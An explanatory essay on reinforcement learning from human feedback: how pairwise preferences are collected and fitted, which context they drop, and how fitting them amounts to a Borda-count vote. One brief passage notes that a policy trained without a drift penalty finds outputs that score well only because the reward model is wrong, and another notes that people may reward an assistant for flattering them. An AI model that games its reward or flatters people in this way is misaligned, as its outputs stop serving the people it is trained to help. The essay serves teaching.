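# Expressive Human Feedback and the Capture of Context in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

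## What does a pairwise preference record, and what does it leave out?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to do things that nobody knows how to score with a formula, such as answering a question helpfully. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to whatever the system does, and the system learns by trial and error to raise that number. This works well for tasks such as a video game with a score. RLHF replaces the designer's rule with people's judgements of the system's outputs.

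The idea dates from 2011, when two groups independently proposed inferring a system's goal from people's preferences between behaviours, according to Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled it up to neural networks that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. Their judges preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's even when the InstructGPT model was over a hundred times smaller. Nathan Lambert explains in his online textbook, the RLHF Book, that RLHF is now one of several stages that developers apply after a model's initial training on text.

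### The procedure

InstructGPT set the pattern. Contractors first wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, which gave a model that at least responded to requests. Then came the feedback:

1. Give the model a request and sample two or more outputs from it.
2. Show the outputs to a person and ask which is better.
3. Fit a reward model, a second network that takes a request and an output and returns a single number, so that the outputs people chose score higher than the ones they passed over.
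4. Train the original model (the "policy", in the field's jargon) to produce outputs to which the reward model gives high scores.

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used about 33,000 requests to train the reward model. To save time, they showed each contractor four to nine outputs at once and asked for a ranking. They then converted each ranking into pairs, which gave six pairs for four outputs and 36 for nine.

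A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the choices in step 2 to the scores in step 3:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two outputs. The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", so the left-hand side is the probability that a person shown both outputs picks $y_1$. The reward model's score for output $y$ as a response to request $x$ is $r(x,y)$, and $e$ is the constant, about 2.718. The symbol $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being picked. An output that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. The probability depends only on the difference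 between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change any prediction.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. For each pair, the training program computes a penalty, $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. The penalty is 0.31 if the reward model scored the winner one point above the loser, and 1.31 if it scored the winner one point below. In *Lecture 2* of his RLHF course, Lambert describes the formula as a useful approximation that worked early on and remained in use.

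In step 4, the policy's objective is the average score minus a second penalty, which grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as. Without this penalty, the policy tends to find outputs that score well because the reward model is wrong about them. Some methods train the policy directly on the preferences, without a separate reward model. The best known is *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows in its derivation that this method rewrites the same preference formula in terms of the policy and fits it to the same pairs. What follows therefore applies to this method too, since any information missing from the pairs is also missing from its training.

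### Why comparisons became standard

Comparisons are quick to make. Contractors for Christiano and colleagues watched two clips of one to two seconds each and took three to five seconds to answer. The team estimated that 5,000 such labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Comparisons also let people judge work they could not produce. Few people can do a backflip or program one, but a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips in sequence from 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

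Pairwise comparisons are also fairly consistent, at least compared with scores. Christiano and colleagues chose them mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing than when scoring. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled test, in which the same 15 experts judged the same 150 Chinese paintings both ways. On Kendall's $W$, a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, the rankings from comparisons reached 0.795 and those from 1-to-5 ratings reached 0.697. The advantage remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. But the comparisons could not show how good a painting was in absolute terms, because a painting can win every comparison in a poor collection. The same is true of a chatbot's answer.

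People's pairwise judgments are only fairly consistent. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, where chance would give 50%. People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 cases. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it is enough to show that a fair share of any disagreement between people may come from each person's own inconsistency.

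Comparisons are also easy to fit. The penalty given above is the one programmers use for any yes-or-no classification problem, and it takes about three lines of code. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, calls the pairwise comparison "a convention, not a law", but its convenience has shaped what developers keep. Many labeling interfaces ask how much better one output is, on a scale of five or eight points, but Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training. Meta used the strength of the preference for Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains, which is some evidence that this particular detail was not worth much.

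### Two people, two choices, one kind of record

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether they can take ibuprofen while on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The assistant produces two accurate answers. The first, in plain language, advises against it unless a doctor or pharmacist agrees, because the combination can cause serious bleeding, and suggests asking about a different painkiller. The second, more technical, explains that ibuprofen impairs platelets and irritates the stomach lining, so the risk of bleeding rises even if the patient's INR (the routine blood test for warfarin's effect) stays in range. A clinician prefers the technical answer and a layperson prefers the plain one, and both choices are sensible.

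The training database now holds two more rows with the same request and the same pair of answers but opposite winners, and neither row identifies the person who chose. Christiano and colleagues describe their own database similarly, with each entry consisting of two clips and a mark for the preferred one. If a person judged the clips equal, the database recorded a half-and-half split, and if the person found them impossible to compare, the entry was discarded. The Bradley-Terry score $r(x,y)$ depends only on the request and the output, so the technical answer gets the same score for clinician and layperson, and that score has to be some compromise between their preferences.

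Developers usually account for disagreement by treating it as error. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. That assumption is reasonable for accidental clicks, but it poorly describes a pharmacist who would choose the technical answer every time. The label alone doesn't show whether a choice was the pharmacist's settled preference or a layperson's accidental click.

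The person choosing between answers is often not the person who asked. InstructGPT's contractors judged answers to requests that mostly came from OpenAI's customers. They were told to infer what the customer wanted and to skip the request if they couldn't tell, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractor's guess might differ from what the customer intended. So a clinician who chooses the technical answer might be choosing what they would want themselves, or might be assuming that the asker is a nurse. Having askers judge the answers to their own requests would remove the guesswork, but Lambert lists whether they should as an open question, since people may reward an assistant for flattering them.

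### Personal, task and utterance context

Researchers noted that feedback depends on circumstances before chatbots became popular. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) objected to the standard assumption that people choose rationally apart from some random noise. The Bradley-Terry formula is the two-option case of this assumption. They argued that models of human feedback need to be personal, contextual and dynamic, and gave the example that a doctor might evaluate information from an AI system more carefully than the average user of a phone assistant would. Their position paper consists largely of research questions and contains no experiment.

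*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) sorts the circumstances of feedback into three kinds. Personal context is the background of the person giving the feedback, which in the example includes whether the chooser is a clinician or a layperson. Task context is what the interaction is for. The asker may be deciding whether to take a tablet tonight or checking a prescription for somebody else. Utterance context is what immediately surrounds the feedback within a longer interaction, such as the asker having just complained that the previous answer was full of jargon.

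A system that predicts preferences only from the chooser's profession can get them wrong. A clinician writing a leaflet for patients will probably pick the plain answer, and a layperson who has managed a parent's warfarin for ten years may well pick the technical one.

Ordinary preference data keeps some of this context. When a comparison comes at the end of a conversation, developers commonly include the earlier turns in the request $x$, so the reward model can use the complaint about jargon and, if the asker wrote it, the statement "I'm a ward pharmacist". The data omits whatever nobody typed, including nearly everything about the person who made the choice. Missing task context was a problem for Ouyang and colleagues, who at first asked contractors whether an output was potentially harmful. They dropped the question because answering it took too much speculation about how somebody would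 eventually use the output.

### More information, or information about the situation?

Metz and colleagues argue that current RLHF often fails to model these contextual factors. They suggest that varied interaction through expressive feedback, which takes a form that lets people convey what they mean, could capture some of the missing context. For example, a clinician who could add a comment to the choice might write "I need the mechanism, I have to explain this to the ward team", and the record would then include the clinician's profession and purpose. They present this as a possibility, within a conceptual framework they built from a survey of 141 papers.

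This proposal is different from the claim that richer labels carry more information, which is usually true. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, while a ranking of nine answers has 362,880 possible orders and so can carry a little over 18 bits. But the ranking doesn't record who made it or for what purpose. If somebody ranks every technical answer above every plain one, that may hint at their profession, but it could as easily reflect their taste. When InstructGPT's contractors evaluated finished models, they gave each output a quality score and eleven yes-or-no flags, including whether it made things up and whether it gave harmful advice. These labels record far more than a bare preference, but they all describe the output.

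Written comments may or may not capture context about the people who write them. The comment "The technical answer never says what to take instead" would help a training system improve the answer but reveals almost nothing about its writer. A tick box marked "clinician" does record personal context, though it is about as inexpressive as an interface can get. Context is one kind of information that feedback can add.

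Metz and colleagues distinguish expressiveness (how well feedback lets people communicate their intentions) from informativeness (how much it reveals about how to update the model). They propose measuring expressiveness by studying users and informativeness by studying the reward model. Neither measurement would show whether feedback captures context. If written reasons make a reward model more accurate for the same number of labels, that supports the claim about information. To support the proposal about context, an experiment would have to show that the reasons help a system distinguish the clinician's choice from the layperson's, or give each of them the answer that suits their situation.

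## What makes feedback expressive?

Someone who dislikes a chatbot's answer can choose a different one, rewrite the bad sentence, explain what is wrong with it, or sigh and close the window. Metz and colleagues wanted one vocabulary for all of these, and for the feedback people give to robots and game-playing programs. They began with 18 papers on feedback in natural language, added 22 on other kinds, and identified six dimensions along which feedback can vary. They later expanded the survey to 141 papers, from 2008 to 2024, and the list to nine dimensions. They checked the framework by interviewing experts and building software around it, so it can organise evidence about feedback but doesn't provide any.

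### Nine dimensions

The table lists the dimensions and shows where an ordinary pairwise click falls on each.

| Dimension | Possible values | A click on the better of two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | evaluate, instruct, describe, none | evaluate |
| Expression form | explicit, implicit | explicit |
| Engagement | proactive, reactive | reactive |
| Target relation | absolute, relative | relative |
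| Content level | instance, feature, meta | instance |
| Target actuality | observed, hypothetical | observed |
| Temporal granularity | single step, segment, episode, entire behaviour | episode (a whole answer) |
| Choice set size | binary, discrete, infinite | binary |
| Exclusivity | single source, mixed | usually single |

The "target" is what the feedback is about, which could be one word, one answer or everything the system does. A hypothetical target is one the person has to imagine, such as a better answer they write themselves. Exclusivity is about whether the system also learns from another source, such as other people or automatic checks. Intent, form, engagement and content level are the most relevant to context.

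People evaluate when they judge how good an output was, instruct when they show or tell the system what to do, and describe when they supply a general rule or fact. For the question about ibuprofen and warfarin, "the technical answer is better" is an evaluation, rewriting the answer's last line to name a safer painkiller is an instruction, and "answers for ward staff should give the mechanism" is a description. People usually have to specify when a rule applies, so those who describe are probably more likely to mention a situation than those who click. People can also give feedback unintentionally, for example by grimacing. Kaufmann and colleagues, who adapted an earlier version of the framework, call such intent "literal" when people are pursuing their own goals. A nurse who copies the technical answer into a handover note, for example, is not trying to teach the system anything. People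 who mean to teach may act differently from people who are getting on with a task.

The distinction between explicit and implicit feedback is unclear. Metz and colleagues define it by whether the person gives the feedback deliberately, yet they list natural language as implicit, alongside gestures and brain signals. This follows from their formal definition, in which a program can use explicit feedback, such as a button press, more or less as it arrives, whereas implicit feedback needs a statistical model to interpret it. A typed comment is deliberate but needs interpreting, so it is explicit by the first definition and implicit by the second. Kaufmann and colleagues classify feedback by its purpose and count natural language as explicit. For capturing context, the need for interpretation matters more, because the reward model never receives what the interpreting model drops.

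Engagement concerns who starts the exchange. People who volunteer feedback, rather than answer a system's request, choose what to judge, and their choice is evidence about what matters to them. Metz and colleagues give the example of the optional thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chatbots. Somebody who rarely uses them probably feels strongly when they do, so a training system should treat that click differently from an answer to a direct question. Metz and colleagues add that silence can count as agreement when people are free to object. That seems right for an attentive user, but a busy nurse may stay silent without agreeing.

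Feedback also varies in content level. It can address one output ("this answer is better"), a feature that many outputs share ("I like answers that explain the mechanism"), or, at the meta level, the circumstances in which the feedback is given. Metz and colleagues imagine a household robot's owner warning it that they have bad eyesight and may confuse small objects. The warning changes how the robot should interpret the owner's other feedback, even though it does not translate into a reward for any behaviour. Thinking time can serve the same purpose, since it may reflect how much the person knows.

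Two existing techniques collect meta-level feedback directly. Skill assessment questions test what a labeler knows about the subject, and distinguishability queries identify which pairs a labeler finds easy to tell apart. The system uses the answers to both to decide how much to trust a label. This would help when a layperson guesses at a pharmacology question, but not when a clinician and a layperson each know what they want and want different things, because both of their labels deserve full trust.

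The more recent survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (August 2026) leaves most of this out and sorts feedback by its mathematical form. Ordinal feedback ranks outputs, cardinal feedback scores them, and linguistic feedback edits them or comments on them. The survey also classifies feedback by whether it concerns one turn or several, where it comes from, and whether it applies to a final output or to the steps that led there. None of these categories covers intent, engagement or the person's situation, and the survey acknowledges that sorting by form abstracts away "operational context". It also uses "meta-level" for comments such as "make the tone more formal", which the older framework would class as feature-level. This scheme suits an engineer choosing a training method, since the form of the data largely decides which methods apply, but it cannot separate comments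 that reveal the speaker's situation from comments that describe only the answer.

### What people can express and what a model can learn

Metz and colleagues also reduced the many criteria for good feedback in the literature to seven qualities. Expressiveness and ease (how little time and effort feedback takes) describe the experience of giving it. Definiteness and context independence concern the interface. Definiteness is how well the system can identify what it has measured, including how sure the person was, and context independence is how little the feedback depends on its circumstances. The other three qualities, informativeness, precision and unbiasedness, concern learning. Precision means that people give the same feedback when asked again, and unbiasedness means that they do not err systematically in one direction.

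Expressiveness depends on what a person wants to say, so a button is fully expressive for someone who only wants to report that a sum is wrong. Researchers can measure expressiveness by asking people whether they were satisfied with the ways they could give feedback, or by offering several kinds of feedback and seeing which ones people choose. They can measure informativeness by examining how much a label reduces the reward model's uncertainty or how much faster the model learns. Metz and colleagues hypothesize that people find instructing and describing more expressive than evaluating, especially when the person is an expert or the system is still unskilled.

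Expressive feedback can still teach a model little of what it was meant to learn. The August survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* analyzes HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which several people compared each pair of answers, scored the difference and wrote comments. The researchers used a simple classifier to predict which answer the majority preferred. One person's choice supplied most of the information the classifier could use, and adding that person's score and written reasons helped only modestly. The reasons did predict how strongly the person preferred the answer, adding about 0.89 bits of information beyond the direction of the choice, compared with roughly zero when the researchers shuffled the reasons among people. Some of that information may be trivial, since a reason that includes the words "slightly better" states the strength directly.

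Comments may still be useful for capturing context, despite the modest result. Each pair has only one majority preference, so the test gave no credit for a comment that explained why one person rightly wanted something else. The classifier also used a small, fixed text encoder to process the comments, and a stronger language model might have extracted more from them.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose the reward model scores the technical and plain answers almost equally, and the system asks a clinician to choose between them. One click may then change the model considerably. But the clinician may find the exchange very inexpressive, having wanted to object that neither answer names an alternative painkiller.

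### From a spoken comment to a reward

Metz and colleagues formally set out the steps by which a training system could use a comment it has received. For example, the clinician might read both answers for 25 seconds and then say, "The technical one, for the bit about platelets. I'm taking this to the ward team, so it should say what to give instead."

1. The interface records a measurement, $m = (v_1, \dots, v_k)$, which is a list of everything it registers. Here the list might hold the transcript of the comment, the pair of answers on the screen and the 25 seconds.
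2. The system separates the intrinsic measurements, $m_{\text{int}}$, which carry the judgement, from the contextual measurements, $m_{\text{ctx}}$, which carry information about the state in which the person gave it. That state includes the person's knowledge and tiredness, what the interface allowed them to do, and how far the model's training had got.
3. A translation algorithm, $\phi$, turns the intrinsic measurements into a target and a value: $\phi(m_{\text{int}}) \rightarrow (\mathcal{T}, r_{\text{fb}})$. The target $\mathcal{T}$ is the behaviour or feature that the comment is about, and $r_{\text{fb}}$ is a number or a relation such as "better than".
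4. The algorithm turns the contextual measurements into a context encoding, $\phi(m_{\text{ctx}}) \rightarrow z$, which is a description in a form that a reward model can process.
5. The system trains the reward model on the targets and values, and uses $z$ either to choose among separate reward models for different groups or as an additional input to a single model. (The section on using recorded context compares such designs.)

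The clinician's comment could come out of this process as follows.

| Part of the measurement | Target | Value | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The technical one" | both answers | technical better than plain | |
| "for the bit about platelets" | one passage of the technical answer | positive | |
| "it should say what to give instead" | a feature: naming an alternative | positive | |
| "I'm taking this to the ward team" | | | audience is ward staff; speaker probably clinical |
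| 25 seconds of reading | | | perhaps familiar with the subject |

A pairwise click would have yielded only the top row. How much the comment yields depends on the translation algorithm. As a simple example, Metz and colleagues mention a sentiment classifier, which labels a text as negative, neutral or positive and returns −1, 0 or +1. It might well return 0 for this comment, which mixes praise with a complaint, and the system would then learn less from the clinician's two sentences than from a click.

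The notation also fits spoken comments imperfectly, because it classifies whole measurements as intrinsic or contextual, and a single remark, like this one, can be both. Metz and colleagues note that evaluative feedback can also contribute to the context encoding, but they leave this out of their formula for simplicity. Most of the context in comments would enter the encoding this way. Translating the remark into the notation is also partly guesswork, since a medical student or a ward clerk could have said the same words. If an algorithm confidently encoded "clinician" and was wrong, the error would carry over into the reward model.

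### Every kind of feedback as a choice

An older account handles the variety of feedback with one formula. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed that whatever people do, they are choosing from a set of options, and that they tend to choose options that lead to behaviour they value. The set is explicit when the system displays it, as with two answers on a screen. It is implicit when people choose from possibilities that nobody has listed, such as all the things they could have said. The probability that a person gives feedback $c^*$ is

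$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c^*)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\left(\beta \, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\right)}$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of options, $\xi$ is a course of behaviour by the system (a complete answer, say), and $r(\xi)$ is its reward. The grounding function $\psi$ connects each option to the behaviour it stands for, since a sentence or a button press has no reward of its own. If an option stands for several behaviours, $\mathbb{E}$ averages their rewards. $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero they choose at random, and at large values they almost always choose the best. When the options are two answers that stand for themselves and $\beta = 1$, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

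Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by supposing that people settle for good-enough options. If we assume only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by a certain amount on average, this form gives the probabilities that add the fewest further assumptions. A larger shortfall means a smaller $\beta$.

The formula is most useful for feedback that does not look like a choice. Suppose a person presses "stop" halfway through the technical answer, when the only other option was to let it run. Suppose also that $\beta = 1$ and the system assigns equal probability to two hypotheses. Under the first, the person dislikes technical detail, so letting the answer finish is worth 2 points less than stopping it. Under the second, they like the detail, and finishing is worth 1 point more. The formula gives an 88% chance of pressing "stop" under the first hypothesis and 27% under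 the second. After the press, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the person dislikes technical detail from 50% to 77%. The system has learned about a preference from an action that the person may have meant only to end the text.

Language works the same way, with the possible utterances as the options. A robot that stands still has obeyed "Do not go into the water", but somebody who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Jeon and colleagues point out that their formula produces this inference automatically, because it weighs what people said against what they could have said. They fit demonstrations, physical corrections, praise and punishment, and even the state of a room into the same scheme. If nobody has walked on the carpet, for example, people probably want it left alone. Since each kind of feedback yields a probability, a system can multiply the probabilities together to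 learn from several kinds at once. Later experiments tested this. The kind of feedback a person chooses is also informative. Someone who stops an answer when they could have corrected it implies that a correction wouldn't have been enough.

The formula is of little help, though, with the clinician and the layperson. The reward $r(\xi)$ depends only on the system's behaviour, so a single reward function for both people has to be a compromise, just as the Bradley-Terry score was. Giving the layperson a smaller $\beta$ would only model that person as choosing less reliably according to the clinician's preferences. A developer could infer a separate reward function for each person or situation, but the formula doesn't specify which circumstances call for one.

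Lindner and El-Assady also object that these models are static, while real people tire, lose interest and learn about the system as they go. They concede that simple models keep learning tractable, which is the main argument for them. More realistic models will probably make learning harder. Jeon and colleagues themselves do not expect the formula to suit every kind of feedback, and they warn that a system with a wrong model of people could infer a worse reward than a designer would write by hand.

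A system can misread feedback if it is wrong about which options the person was choosing from. A clinician who picks the technical answer from two may have wanted a third that the system never offered, and when the set of options is implicit, the system has to guess what was in it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examined what happens when a robot assumes one set and the person chose from another. The damage varied widely with the type of mismatch, and under certain conditions it was zero on average. The experiments mostly drew the sets at random, so they show that the problem can be serious or harmless, but not which is more common with real people.

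Metz and colleagues build on the choice account. Their step from measurement to target is similar to the grounding function, and they add a separate route for context, which the older formula lacks. The older formula always requires the system to consider what else the person could have done. In the newer notation, the system does this only if the designer of the translation algorithm includes it.

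### Comments reveal context but also depend on it

In the framework's account of context independence, Metz and colleagues expect gestures and natural language to vary considerably from person to person, and expect outside circumstances to influence simple scores and comparisons less. A comparison also provides its own point of reference, because the person judges each answer against the other. They also argue that feedback people generate themselves can reveal a background that fixed options would hide. Both claims are plausible, and together they imply that more open feedback contains more evidence about context, but that a system needs more context to use that evidence.

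In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) paired online workers in a flight-booking game and gave one worker in each pair hidden preferences about airlines, prices and stops. That player saw three flights and described the one they wanted, and the partner tried to learn the preferences well enough to book later flights without asking. The researchers collected 2,568 descriptions and built a model that inferred preferences from both which flight the player wanted and why they described it in those words. For example, someone who asks for "the JetBlue flight" when it is also the expensive one suggests that they care about the airline but leaves open whether they would rather pay less. The model was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that used the words only to identify a flight.

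This is good evidence that people's wording reveals preferences that their choices alone do not. But the model always had the list of flights. One player, for example, asked for the flight that cost 64 dollars. The remark suggests a taste for cheap flights if the other two cost more, but if they cost less, it suggests that the player chose for some reason other than price. Without the list, the remark is nearly useless for predicting the next booking.

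Comments on chatbot answers can depend on context that is harder to list. Suppose a layperson and a clinician both call the answer on warfarin "too technical", and the clinician's reason is that the text is for a patient leaflet. Both want plainer wording now, but next week the clinician may ask a similar question before a ward round and want the mechanism explained. A system that has stored only the comment will probably give the wrong kind of answer.

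Metz and colleagues recommend recording contextual factors alongside the feedback, so that developers can see how much the feedback depends on them. This is sensible, and comments can only partly replace such records. The clinician's comment "too technical" becomes useful for later questions once the system also has information about the leaflet, which the clinician may see no reason to mention.

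## What does a reward model learn when the context is missing?

A reward model has to give each answer one score, even when it has no information about who chose the answer or why. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what that score will be. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model.

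They list four sources of it. People may know things that the system doesn't receive, as when their preferences vary with the day of the week but the data has no dates. Developers may combine comparisons that people made by different criteria, such as helpfulness in one batch and harmlessness in another. People may want different things. People also make errors, which fit the definition because a lapse of attention affects the choice but isn't recorded. The clinician and the layperson who disagree about warfarin are an example of people wanting different things, and the leaflet that the clinician forgot to mention is an example of missing information.

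In their notation, $u(a,z)$ is the utility of output $a$ to someone in hidden context $z$, where $z$ might be the person's profession, their purpose or both. People choose whichever output has more utility in their own context, and split evenly on ties. The training data therefore reflects only the proportion of contexts in which one output beats another:

$$p(a,b) = \Pr_z\big[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr_z\big[u(a,z) = u(b,z)\big]$$

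### Reward learning as an election

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to such data ranks the outputs by Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century scholar Jean-Charles de Borda. For a set $\mathcal{A}$ of outputs, the Borda count of output $a$ is

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

This is the chance that $a$ beats an output picked at random from the set. The sum includes the comparison of $a$ with itself, which counts as a tie, worth one half.

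The proof is short. Training adjusts the scores until no small change to any of them would reduce the total penalty. Setting the derivative for each score to zero gives

$$\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

The left side is the number of wins that the fitted scores predict for $a$. The right side is the average number of wins $a$ actually gets, which is its Borda count times the number of outputs. The left side equals $f(r(a))$, where $f(t) = \sum_b \sigma(t - r(b))$ is the same function for every output. Since $f$ rises with $t$, an output with more wins must have a higher score. Regularisation, a small penalty on large scores, adds another term that rises with the score, so the ranking does not change.

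The equation is much older than RLHF. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. Siththaranjan and colleagues added the interpretation that, when raters differ, a step engineers regard as statistical estimation is also a vote.

### The layperson and the clinician, with numbers

Suppose that 80% of raters are laypeople, who prefer the plain answer by 0.1 units of utility, and 20% are clinicians, who prefer the technical answer by 1.0. The average advantage of the technical answer is

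$$0.2 \times 1.0 - 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.12$$

A developer who wanted to maximise average utility with one answer for everybody would therefore choose the technical one. But if people always pick the answer they prefer, the plain answer wins 80% of comparisons. Its Borda count is $(0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65$, and the technical answer's is $(0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35$. Without regularisation, the fitted scores must satisfy $\sigma(r_{\text{plain}} - r_{\text{technical}}) = 0.8$, so the plain answer leads by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The lead would be the same if the clinicians' preference were a hundred times as strong.

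If each row also includes the rater's profession, the reward model can fit both groups, because all the laypeople chose the plain answer and all the clinicians chose the technical one. (With choices this uniform, the best-fitting lead in reward for each group's preferred answer would be infinite without regularisation.) If the system also has the asker's profession, it can give each group the answer it prefers. Average utility is then 0.20 higher than if everyone got the plain answer. Giving everyone the technical answer would raise it by 0.12 over the same baseline.

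The profession field doesn't record how much anyone cares which answer they get, though. If the system doesn't know a user's profession, it still has no evidence that the technical answer is better on average. Recorded context only lets the system match answers to people, and only if that context is available when it answers.

The example also depends on people choosing without error. Suppose each person follows the Bradley-Terry formula with their own utilities, so that laypeople, who barely care, pick the plain answer only 52% of the time, while clinicians pick the technical one 73% of the time. The technical answer then wins 52.6% of all comparisons, and the reward model ranks it first, in line with average utility. If everyone chooses ten times as decisively ($\beta = 10$ in the formula of Jeon and colleagues), the plain answer wins 58% of comparisons and ranks first again. More consistent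 raters can therefore make the aggregate ranking worse, because inconsistent choices are evidence that a preference is weak.

### What else the vote can get wrong

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants, most of whom are well off. Most of its users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which benefits the majority slightly but harms poorer students a great deal.

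Under Borda count, an output that the majority prefers to every alternative can still lose. In another of their examples, output A has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, output B has a utility of 3 for 90% (including everyone who likes A) and 1 for the others, and output C has a utility of 2 for everyone. A has the highest average utility and beats each of the others 60 to 40. Yet B's Borda count is 0.60 and A's is 0.57, because B beats C 90 to 10. If C is removed, A wins. The ranking of two outputs can therefore depend on which other outputs the developer sampled.

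In some cases, no method could do better with the same data. Suppose half of one population gains 3 from the technical answer and half loses 1, while in another population half gains 1 and half loses 3. The technical answer is better on average for the first population and worse for the second, but both split evenly when asked to choose, so their choices can't distinguish the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that preference learning usually does rank outputs by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to each one. Careless clicking might meet that condition, but the disagreement between clinicians and laypeople doesn't, because it is about particular answers.

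One argument for Borda count is that it turns each person's utilities into percentiles before averaging them, so nobody can dominate by having extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues concede that catering to the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Halpern and colleagues note that the rule also favours compromises that few people strongly object to, though the usual complaint is that these compromises tend to be bland.

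Later work has mostly narrowed where the theorem applies or measured the damage, without disputing the theorem. The proof assumes that each output's score can be adjusted independently, but a real reward model computes all its scores with shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues explain that, because of this sharing, a simple linear reward model can give the lower score to an output that every rater prefers. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have since shown that suitably reweighting the comparisons can restore agreement with unanimous preferences. Many developers also take a majority vote among the raters of each pair before training. The system then ranks outputs by how many head-to-head majorities they win, and treats an 80–20 split the same as a unanimous choice.

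*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) introduces a measure of the damage, the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that training delivers. Halpern and colleagues give bounds for utilities between 0 and 1, where $\eta$ measures how decisively people choose. When $\eta$ is large, the worst-case ratio for ordinary reward learning without a penalty on drift is at least about $\eta$ and at most of order $\eta^2$. No method that takes one comparison from each person can guarantee a ratio below about $\eta/2$. These worst-case bounds don't indicate how much a typical chatbot loses.

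A system can learn more if it links several judgements to one person. If each person makes only one comparison, an indifferent population looks the same as one split between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to separate the types of rater under certain conditions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related result that requires rankings of three or more outputs, which also provide several linked judgements. An anonymous rater number is therefore useful contextual information, even though it does not describe the person.

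### Why raters might misreport

If training is a vote, raters can vote tactically. Suppose there are three answers: a plain one, a technical one and a refusal to discuss medicines. Laypeople, now 60% of raters, rank them in that order. Clinicians rank the technical answer first, the plain one second and the refusal last. If everyone reports their preferences honestly, the plain answer has a Borda count of 0.70 and the technical one 0.63. But if the clinicians falsely report that they prefer the refusal to the plain answer, a comparison that doesn't involve their favourite, the plain answer falls to 0.57 and the technical one wins.

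Borda count has long been known for this weakness, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that reward learning inherits it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that contributors could also influence the outcome by choosing which comparisons to supply. A rater gains nothing by lying when there are only two answers, and to gain from it in larger sets needs some idea of how others will vote. Paid contractors who see random pairs probably lack both this knowledge and a motive to lie, but an organised group that uses a chatbot's public feedback buttons might have both. Raters can therefore have an incentive to lie, but none of these works measures how often anybody acts on it.

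Recording who answered would remove the clinicians' particular reason to lie, since they would get the technical answer anyway. It might also give people a reason to lie about their profession.

### Detecting hidden context without naming it

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proposed a method for finding out where hidden context matters when nobody has recorded it. In distributional preference learning, the reward model produces a range of possible utilities for each output in place of one score. The simpler version gives each output its own mean and standard deviation ($m_a$ and $s_a$ for output $a$), and predicts that $a$ beats $b$ with probability

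$$\Phi\Big((m_a - m_b) \big/ \sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}\Big)$$

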